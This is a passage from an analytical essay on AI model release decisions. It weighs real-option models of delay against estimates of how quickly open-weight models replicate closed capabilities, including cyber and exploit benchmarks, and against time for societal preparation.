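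Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly when the potential damage is large. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse. Second, faster growth makes output in the distant future a larger share of total output, so a short delay at the start loses relatively little of it.

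These decades are not a forecast for model weights. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that one planner controls adoption everywhere, whereas a single developer cannot stop others from releasing something similar. They also assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how few sectors adopt the technology. They call this a simplification and mention experiments in a few sectors as a topic for future work.

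The result about private firms carries over more easily. Firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. Suppose the developer in the worked example counts only half of the harm from a dangerous model, or 150. Releasing now then seems to be worth 50 to the developer, and waiting seems to be worth 42.5 + 25.5k. The developer will wait only if k is above about 0.29, although 0.06 is enough from society's point of view, so it can release too soon even if it applies the theory correctly.

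Acemoglu and Lensman show that regulators can improve on the market by keeping a new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of a disaster is low enough. Hosted access allows similar restrictions, but an open-weight release makes the model available to every sector at once.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns about a technology both by waiting and by scaling it up. In each period the firm decides how far to scale up, and it can never scale back. It may know more than the regulator and does not bear all of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society gets the best guarantee against the worst case when the regulator caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up if it controlled the technology itself.

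The firm is still free to go more slowly. Since it is more willing than society to take risks, it will hold back only if it has a good reason, and then society benefits too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other policy with the same guarantee would remain worth keeping at every later stage. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation, much like the regulatory sandboxes in which firms test products under supervision.

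A developer can publish weaker models before stronger ones and learn from each, though it cannot release a single set of weights gradually. Recent history gives this approach some support. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause on training more powerful models now looks premature, because the systems that followed did not cause significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. But lessons from weaker models may not hold for a model with a new dangerous ability.

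Most of these models concern a planner or regulator. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) instead models when a company should release changes to its product. The company can make what Buhai calls patches, which are cheap and easy to reverse, or pivots, such as a new base model, which are expensive and harder to reverse. It does best to wait until its private assessment of the product crosses one of two thresholds, and then make the corresponding change. This produces quiet periods, small updates and occasional large releases.

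Buhai predicts that companies will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release, and proposes checking this against their release notes and evaluation reports. If he is right, outsiders will get the least new evidence when they most need it to judge a release. In his model, the costs fall on the company and its investors, so the release timing that is best for them may not be best for the public. The patches in his model also suit hosted products better than published weights, which the company cannot replace.

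### When preserving options is a mistake

MichaelA thinks arguments for preserving option value often have some merit but are usually oversimplified. Waiting can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will become more beneficial. If neither is likely, and the action looks good, people should probably act. In the worked example, waiting reduces the value of a release from 20 to 17 if the developer learns nothing and changes nothing in the meantime.

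MichaelA points out that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether, though people also tend to assume that they can take the same action later with the same results. Suppose the tests have a one-in-five chance of revealing the truth. Waiting is then worth 27.2 if the delay reduces the later value by 15%, but only 19.2 if it reduces it by 40%, which is less than the value of releasing now. An action also makes less difference over time if the same thing would have happened anyway, which is the general form of the replication objection.

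Waiting can also be worthwhile without any new information, if the developer or others use the time to make a release less harmful. If better defences halved the loss from a dangerous model to 150, releasing the model one period late would be worth 42.5, even if the developer still did not know whether it was dangerous. The value of finding out would fall from 51 to 25.5, because there would be less harm to avoid. Gans observes that a planner who intends to invest more in reducing harm has less need to learn about it first.

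The estimates of harm and benefit can matter more than the option calculation. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this effect was considerably less important than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to people in other countries. In the worked example too, releasing now is better if a dangerous model would cause a loss of less than 60, even if the developer is certain to learn the truth by waiting.

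## Estimating how soon others will release an equivalent model

The worked example assumed that nobody else would publish an equivalent model during the developer's six-month wait. Whether that is realistic depends on the replication lag, the time between one model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates made between October 2025 and December 2026 range from about three to ten months. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tests used and in what researchers count as a match.

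### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers give open and closed models the same test, find the earliest closed model that scored as high as a given open model, and measure the lag between their release dates. For example, on 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, released on 20 January 2025, reached several of the same scores, so the lag was a little over four months.

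A new model rarely matches an older one exactly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore more than eight months behind GPT-5, which it beat, but only five months behind Gemini 3 Pro if a difference of two points counts as a tie.

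In October 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, based on when the best models of each kind reached the same scores. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch AI reported as about three months. Individual gaps varied a great deal. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 was released, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

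Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI tested significance by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous because a model that is probably still worse can pass. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

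The matching rule changes the estimate by two months, which is more than the difference between the 2025 and 2026 estimates. Four months is also well inside the 2025 confidence interval. The two estimates are therefore only weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is

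1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from its full set of results, then compares a new Chinese model's ability with that of earlier American models. Strictly speaking, this measures how far China is behind the United States, but the leading Chinese models CAISI has tested recently have all had public weights.

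In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put the model only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its nine tests in advance, and two of them were not public. On CAISI's ability scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

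CAISI then tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A model's lag can therefore depend on which ability is measured, and in this case it was shorter for cyber ability, the more dangerous of the two.

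### Public tests make the lag look shorter

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also show that the measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both scored between 95% and 100%, so the problems were too easy to reveal a gap. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6, which got 60%.

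Across 17 benchmarks with about 110 usable comparisons, open models in 2026 were roughly four to six months behind closed models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

One likely reason is that developers of open models train more heavily on tasks like those in public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason. The private tests may also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results, and it still found a large gap on PortBench.

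Someone deciding whether to release a model cares about what people can do with the alternatives in practice. Private tests probably measure this better than public ones, because nobody can prepare for them. A developer that has only public results should assume the real lag is longer than those results indicate.

### Estimates for cyber capabilities

AISI has published the most detailed comparison of hacking skills. It gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

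AISI gives less weight to the seven-month figure because it has fewer long simulations than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for cyber skills. Jaeho Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is stronger than GLM-5.2, yet the estimated lag is at the top of AISI's range. The difference between the two groups' tests may explain this. But the best closed models also improved unusually fast in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and AISI had warned that its July result did not show whether open models would repeat those jumps.

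### Is the gap closing?

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as open models can.

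For open models, Mozilla calculates a doubling time of only 3.9 months. If open and closed models both continued at their current rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But a similar extrapolation has already failed. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend in one composite index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this projection because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

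Long-term trends in the lag are hard to establish because researchers who compare different years are usually comparing results from different tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so one fixed set should not be used to measure all models. A test that separates the best models of 2026 would have been too hard for every model of 2023, and today's leading models all get nearly full marks on a test from 2023.

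The main estimates are:

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 to 3.5 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 with a stricter match |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
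| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo | 3 and 6 |

### Parity depends on the task

An open model can match the best closed models at finding security flaws and still be far behind at exploiting them. These are different skills because, as Anthropic explains, triggering a bug is enough to show that it exists, but to do any harm an attacker has to build an exploit, a program that uses the bug to gain some control over the system. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

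CyberGym tests the first skill by having models trigger errors to confirm flaws in source code. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests the second. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards arbitrary code execution.

Z.ai ran both tests on GLM-5.3 and published the results in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). On CyberGym, the model scored 84.5%, just above the 83.8% listed for Anthropic's best model. GLM-5.3 attempted each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks once, so the difference of about 11 tasks could easily be chance. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's model 78.0%. On a third test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 293 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

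Sources differ on which Anthropic model Z.ai used for comparison. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) names Claude Mythos 5, but Z.ai's table lists "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", which suggests a publicly available version with its safeguards on. If so, the unrestricted model might score higher, and the apparent tie on CyberGym would be less impressive.

In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the government evaluators AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. The strongest closed models, with some safeguards switched off, achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 did better on AISI's 32-step network attack, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts,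 while the best closed model did so in seven of ten.

The security company Irregular also tested Kimi K3, running the model on its own hardware. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model could do that at the end of 2025, and closed models first did it in early 2026, so the lag on this measure was roughly half a year or less. Kimi K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest tests, which involve finding new flaws in real software, but did not solve any of them.

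A single successful attempt shows that a model has a capability, but not that the model is a good substitute. An attacker who needs to break into one particular network would much prefer a model that succeeds seven times in ten to one that succeeds once in ten, though the lower rate may not matter to an attacker who can try thousands of poorly defended networks.

A substitute also does not have to match the best model. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases of the browser. GLM-5.3 is already good enough for an attacker who wants to do this, even though it is well behind on ExploitBench.

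### Why the lag may be different for a withheld model

Almost all of these estimates concern closed models that the public could already use through hosted access. They compare release dates, but developers finish models before they release them. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher than o3 on Epoch AI's index, came out in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. A developer who has just finished a model should count from the earlier date, because its wait for an equivalent has already begun by then.

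An average also gives little guidance about a model that leaps ahead. Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* reports that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution with 18 bugs, while GPT-5.5, released in the same month, did so with one. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), also at Epoch AI, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. If open models stay four to seven months behind the trend, they would need 11 to 14 months to match a model that far ahead.

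Open models can also improve suddenly. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% in CAISI's tests. The two set-ups differed, and GLM-5.3 would probably score slightly lower in CAISI's, since GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in Z.ai's table but 21.4% in CAISI's report. Even so, GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview in four months than the trend would have suggested.

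Researchers can also only measure gaps that have closed. If no open model has yet matched a closed model's new capability, that gap is missing from most averages, however long it eventually lasts. The estimates measure how far back one has to go to find a closed model like today's best open one, but a developer needs to know how long open models will take to match a closed model that exists now. The two figures will be similar only if open and closed models keep improving at a steady pace and developers keep publishing weights, and neither is guaranteed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, and Mozilla notes that the American government considered a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

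The lag is irrelevant for many developers because their models are not at the frontier. Eleven days before OpenAI published the larger gpt-oss model on 5 August 2025, Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen3 model that scores five points higher on Epoch AI's index, so users looking for general ability already had a better open model. In such cases the developer should compare its model with what people can download today. It still has to check the particular capability that worries it, since a model with a mediocre overall score may be unusually good at one dangerous task.

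### Distillation as a route to a substitute

Distillation can shorten the time before others release an equivalent of a hosted model, because they can train their own models on its answers. If a developer withholds a model completely, nobody outside can distil it.

People disagree about how much this has helped open models. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. This could be because the public versions of closed models block much of the work of building exploits, so anyone who copies their answers will collect few examples of it. The copy would then be close to the original in areas where answers were available and much weaker at building exploits, which fits Kimi K3's results.

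They also fit other explanations. Irregular thinks open models trail mainly in reliability over long attacks, and less in basic security knowledge. Building an exploit takes many steps, each dependent on the last, so an unreliable model would do badly at it regardless of how its developer had trained it.

GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can gain from its own training. Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training. The model practised on many varied simulated tasks, and automated graders checked its work. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled in two months, and Z.ai writes that the cyber skills developed faster than it had expected. This kind of training does not depend on another model's answers. However, this is Z.ai's own account, and it does not rule out some use of distillation as well.

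The best evidence would come from a model that outsiders could not query at all. Mythos Preview is an imperfect example because selected organisations had access to it. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it after four months, but this does not clearly show that restricting access made little difference. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a related model, to the public by June, so other developers had at least some access to the outputs of a similar system.

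Distillation is a plausible reason to expect a shorter lag for a hosted model than for one withheld completely, though a developer should not put a precise number on the difference. The lag may also depend on what the host allows. If the host effectively blocks a dangerous capability, other developers cannot easily copy it, even if they can copy the model's general skills.

### A procedure for making an estimate

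Suppose that in December 2026 a developer has a model that achieves arbitrary code execution on 30 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, and wants to know how soon people will be able to get a similar model elsewhere. The developer could estimate this in four steps.

1. **Name the capability.** "Good at hacking" is too broad, because GLM-5.3 is level with the frontier at confirming flaws and well behind at exploiting them. The developer should specify a test, a score that would count as a match, and the conditions, such as how much time the model has and whether an expert helps it. It should also ask whether a lower score would already be enough to cause the harm it fears.

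2. **List the substitutes that already exist.** The developer should run the best open models through the same test, after removing their refusals and fine-tuning them for the task. It should also consider hosted models with weak safeguards. If any of these models passes, there is already a substitute and the developer can skip the next step.

3. **Choose the relevant lag.** For this model, a lag in cyber skills is more useful than one from a general index, and private tests are more useful than public ones. The estimates from AISI and Epoch AI give four to seven months. The developer then has to consider how its own case differs. If the model is a leap of the same size as Mythos Preview, the lag could be 11 to 14 months. If the developer already offers hosted access, distillation may bring it towards the lower end. The time since it finished the model also counts as part of the wait.

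4. **State a range.** Here a reasonable one would be 4 to 14 months. The low end allows for another open model improving as quickly as GLM-5.3 did, and the high end assumes that open models stay on their earlier trend. The developer should record the date and the reasons for each end of the range, and repeat the second step whenever somebody publishes a strong new open model, because a single release can reduce the remaining time to zero.

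## Adjusting the value of waiting for replication

In the worked example, waiting was worth 17 + 51k, where k is the chance that the developer learns the truth during a six-month wait. That calculation left out the possibility that someone else publishes an equivalent model first. Firms face the same problem when they put off an investment that a competitor could also make, and economists have studied how much such competition reduces the value of waiting.

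### How competitors wear down an option

The owner of a stock option can wait to use it without worrying that another investor will use it first. Most business opportunities are not exclusive in this way, as Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004) point out in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm's option to open a shop in an attractive location lasts only until a competitor opens one there.

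An early model of the problem is Trigeorgis's *Anticipated competitive entry and early preemptive investment in deferrable projects* (1991). Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010) explain in *Strategic investment under uncertainty* that the model can represent competition in two ways. If the firm can anticipate its competitors' arrival, their entry acts as a steady cost of waiting. If they arrive at random, the firm risks a sudden loss at an unknown date. In both cases the firm should invest earlier than it would without competitors.

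The mathematics of the two cases is similar. Weeds (2000) shows in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* that a constant hazard rate works like an addition to the discount rate. If equivalent models arrive at a rate of 0.25 a month, anything their arrival would destroy loses value at 25% a month. The worked example deducts 15% for a six-month delay, which is only about 2.7% a month.

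Competitors also react to each other. Suppose two identical firms can enter a market and the first to enter takes all of it. Each wants to move just before the other, so each keeps bringing its entry forward until entering is barely profitable, which economists call pre-emption. Weeds notes that in this extreme case waiting has no extra value, and the usual rule of investing whenever the expected value is positive becomes correct again. *Option Exercise Games* finds that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting even when firms share a market.

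Huisman and colleagues give a numerical example in which entering the market costs 100 and the second firm can still enter later. A firm that never expected a competitor would break even by entering when demand reached 4.7 on their scale, but would do best to wait until 8.2. The threat of pre-emption makes one firm enter at 6.3, which removes just over half of the gap between those two levels. If demand starts at 8, there is a 28% chance that both firms enter together, and each then earns about half of what it would have earned by entering second.

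Firms rarely know exactly when a competitor will act. Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999) consider a firm facing this uncertainty in *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information*. For any given plan, the value of the firm's option equals its value without competition multiplied by the chance of moving first. One of their examples is Wal-Mart, which opened shops in towns too small for a second discount store.

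Adding a competitor can sometimes make the first firm wait longer. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe a model in which the first of three firms to act waits longer than the first of two, though not as long as a firm with no competitors. With three firms, the leader expects the next one to follow sooner, so it has less to gain from being first. The same may apply to an AI developer whose newly published model would lead for only a few weeks.

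These economic models measure what a firm loses when a competitor acts first. Society loses less, because users still get an AI model. Its loss is the developer's power to prevent the release if tests show that the model is dangerous.

### Adding replication to the worked example

Let r be the probability that someone else publishes an equivalent model before the developer's six-month wait ends, and suppose that it brings the same benefits and harms. The developer's own decision then no longer matters. Society gets an untested model one period late, which is worth 17. If nobody else publishes, waiting is worth 17 + 51k, as before. The expected value of waiting is therefore

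17r + (17 + 51k)(1 − r) = 17 + 51k(1 − r).

The product k(1 − r) is the chance that the developer learns the truth in time to act on it. An immediate release is worth 20, and waiting is worth more only when this product exceeds 3/51, or about 0.06.

| Chance of learning the truth | Value of waiting if r = 0 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 68 | 42.5 | 22.1 |
| k = 0.5 | 42.5 | 29.75 | 19.55 |
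| k = 0.1 | 22.1 | 19.55 | 17.51 |

When there is a 50% chance that somebody else publishes first, the developer should still wait if testers are certain to learn the truth, because waiting is worth 42.5. If testers have only a 10% chance of learning it, waiting is worth 19.55 and the developer should release now. The right decision can therefore change with the quality of the tests, even if the competition stays the same.

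The value of waiting, 19.55, is only slightly below the value of releasing, and it is calculated as if users go without a model for the full six months even if a competitor releases an equivalent sooner. Such a release would end the developer's chance to learn, but it would also give users a model. If it came halfway through the period, waiting would be worth about 20.3, slightly more than releasing.

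Many substitutes are partial. Kimi K3, for example, could confirm security flaws but did not reach the most serious kind of exploit. If a substitute does a fraction q of the harm the developer's model could do, the developer can still prevent the rest, and waiting is worth 17 + 51k(1 − rq). With k = 0.5 and r = 0.9, a full substitute reduces the value of waiting to 19.55, but one that does half the harm reduces it only to about 31.

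Replication is also a weaker argument for release when the model already looks more harmful than useful. If the model has a 0.7 probability of being safe, releasing it now is worth −20. Waiting is worth −17, even if a competitor is certain to publish an equivalent at the end of the period. The difference is small and comes only from delaying the harm, but the competitor's release gives the developer no reason to publish first.

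### The race between learning and replication

Both k and r rise with the length of the wait, because a longer wait gives both testers and competitors more time. To compare the two, assume constant hazard rates, m for learning and s for replication. If learning takes six months on average and replication takes four, m is 1/6 per month and s is 1/4 per month. Four months is the average lag that Epoch AI measured on its general index in 2026.

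The race is still undecided at time t if neither event has happened, which has probability e^(−(m+s)t). The chance that learning happens in the next short interval dt is m dt. Adding up these chances from the start until time T gives the probability that learning comes first and within the limit:

∫₀ᵀ m e^(−(m+s)t) dt = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)T)).

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that learning wins if there is no time limit, and the rest of the formula is the chance that the race ends before T. Commey derives the same formula for a similar race, in which selected defenders try to deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute.

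With the rates above, the chance that learning comes before replication is 0.29 within three months, 0.37 over the six-month wait in the worked example, and 0.40 with no time limit. Using 0.37 in place of k(1 − r) makes waiting worth about 35.7, compared with 49.2 if there were no competitors. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when replication is more likely to come first, because the loss that testers might prevent is so large.

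A long wait can also achieve very little. In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection, while attackers need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then has only an 11% chance of protecting anyone before the attackers catch up, and a longer one would barely help because the chance can never exceed one in nine.

Several competitors who are each slow to replicate a model can still produce the first equivalent quickly. If they work independently, their hazard rates add up, so three developers who each need a year on average will produce the first equivalent in four months on average. Commey also adds up the hazard rates of different routes to a substitute, including theft, distillation and independent development. The sum is less reliable when the routes depend on a common event, such as the publication of a new training method that every competitor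 can use.

Fast replication reduces the value of waiting, but it is a weaker reason not to start waiting. Suppose a developer can release at any moment and is deciding whether to wait another day. If testers learn the truth that day, society avoids an expected loss of 60 (0.2 × 300). If a competitor publishes that day, the wait has delayed users by at most a day. Otherwise, waiting reduces the release's value of 20 by about 2.7% a month, or 0.54. The extra day is worthwhile if the monthly rate of learning exceeds about 0.9% (0.54 / 60), however fast competitors are.

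The condition on k(1 − r) is stricter because it applies to a developer who commits to waiting the whole six months. Fixed costs have a similar effect. If setting up the tests costs 10 regardless of how long they run, the wait has to be worth at least 30, and fast competitors can easily reduce its value below that.

### Planning for a random date or a fixed one

Sometimes a developer knows when an equivalent will appear, for example because a competitor has announced a release date. If that date is four months away, testers who need six months on average have a 1 − e^(−4/6) = 0.49 chance of finishing before it. After that date, the option has no value because withholding the model no longer prevents anything.

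This is better than the 0.40 chance with a random date, although replication takes four months on average in both cases. When the date is random, an equivalent has a 22% chance of appearing in the first month, before testers have had time to do much. Sometimes it appears much later than expected, but the extra months are less useful because the testers have often already finished.

Uncertainty about the date of replication makes waiting less valuable, even though uncertainty about how harmful a model is makes it more valuable. In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda found a similar effect for a firm deciding when to launch a product whose market will start to decline at an unknown date. Greater uncertainty about that date can reduce the value of the firm's option, because the decline may begin soon after the firm invests.

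A developer should plan differently for the two cases. If the date is fixed, it can choose the combination of tests that will reveal the most by then. It can use a test that takes three and a half months, but one that takes five would finish too late to inform this decision. The value of waiting also declines as the date approaches. With one month left, testers who have not yet learned the truth have only a 15% chance of doing so in time.

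If an equivalent appears at a random date with a constant hazard rate, the same three-and-a-half-month test has only a 42% chance of finishing first. The developer should therefore start with short tests that could change the decision on their own, even if one long test would eventually reveal more. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda note that, under a constant hazard rate, a firm that has waited three months without incident knows no more about the remaining time than it did at the start. The passage of time alone is therefore no reason to stop waiting if the evidence and the chance of learning haven't changed.

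The real pattern is probably somewhere in between. Competitors are unlikely to match a major advance within days, but their chance of matching it rises as they catch up. The hypothetical developer with the strong exploit-writing model estimated that an equivalent would appear in 4 to 14 months. If every date in that range is equally likely, testers who need six months on average have a 75% chance of finishing first. This developer could run longer tests for the first four months, then switch to shorter ones while checking each strong new open model as it comes out.

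### What a few months can achieve

Critics of withholding often say that it delays access by only a few months. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the models anyone can get trail the most capable ones by no more than a few months. They argue that governments should therefore concentrate on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for longer would require increasingly strict controls, such as licences for new models and limits on hosted access.

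Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is automated software testing. For years, freely available programs have found security flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers could use them, but defenders had the same tools and better access to the systems they were protecting, so the tools became an important part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in technology were not painless, and that teenagers could once take major websites offline. They also accept that evaluations before deployment could give defenders more time to prepare. They argue mainly against relying on restriction for the long term, and a single developer can wait four months without any of the government powers they worry about.

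If others replicate a withheld model within months, legitimate users wait only months for its capabilities. The objection that replication makes the benefit of delay temporary therefore also applies to users' losses, except those that outlast the delay, such as the theft of data that a defender could have prevented with the model.

The benefit of a delay depends on the type of harm. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry from the effective altruism community, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing state risks, which build up for as long as a situation lasts, from step risks, which come from a single change. If a published model would let criminals steal 10 million dollars a month, a four-month delay prevents 40 million dollars of theft, even if thefts then occur at that rate.

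A delay helps much less against a one-off harm that will happen soon after release, whoever publishes the model. If publication leads to a deadly outbreak and nothing else changes, a four-month delay gives the victims four more months of life but does not save them. The worked example overstates the value of waiting in this case because it discounts later harm as well as later benefits. Someone who thinks a death next year is as bad as a death today should not discount deaths.

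A single catastrophe can still be a state risk if its probability builds up over time. Suppose a published model creates a 2% chance of a major biological attack each month until good protection is ready in two years. Publishing now leaves people exposed for 24 months, with a 38% chance of an attack. Publishing after four months leaves them exposed for 20 months and reduces the chance to 33%. But this assumes the protection will be ready on the same date either way. If nobody starts work on it until the weights are public, the delay does not shorten the exposure.

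In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner treats preparation as the main purpose of a delay. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between knowing what malicious people will soon be able to do with AI and the moment they can do it. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly, so trying to restrict access indefinitely would become more invasive and less effective. But she thinks opponents of restriction are wrong to stop there, because the danger remains and society has to use the buffer to prepare for it.

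For cyberattacks, Toner suggests warning the operators of critical infrastructure and helping them improve their security, building the newest AI capabilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biological attacks, she suggests improving the screening of orders for dangerous materials, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these measures as illustrations rather than expert recommendations, and many of them do not use AI.

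Toner describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can temporarily hold back open releases, which ends the buffer later, and evaluators can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, which starts it sooner. A buffer can therefore be longer than the replication lag. If evaluators forecast a capability three months before the first model has it, and an open model matches it four months after that first model, defenders have seven months to prepare.

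Seven months is enough for some of these measures and far too short for others. If an equivalent model takes four months on average to appear, the race formula gives a software fix that takes two months on average to deploy roughly a 67% chance of being ready first. A new system for making vaccines that takes two years has roughly a 14% chance. Short delays are therefore more useful against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, unless the biological defences are already nearly finished.

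Preparation also has an advantage over testing because it remains useful after somebody else publishes. A late release was worth 42.5 in the earlier case where defences halved the loss from a dangerous model, and it is worth just as much if a competitor is certain to publish at the end of the wait. Under the same conditions, a wait used only for tests would be worth 17. The lasting value of preparation is the strongest reply to the replication objection, provided that people do prepare.

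There is little evidence that societies will reliably build resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Tse and colleagues include resilience in the release decision, so a model that is too dangerous for a society today can become acceptable once its defences improve, but they add that defences have to improve faster than open models do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present as a narrow window in which threats are still comparatively limited, and argues that preparation should reinforce efforts to govern AI rather than replace them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to changing what AI systems can do.

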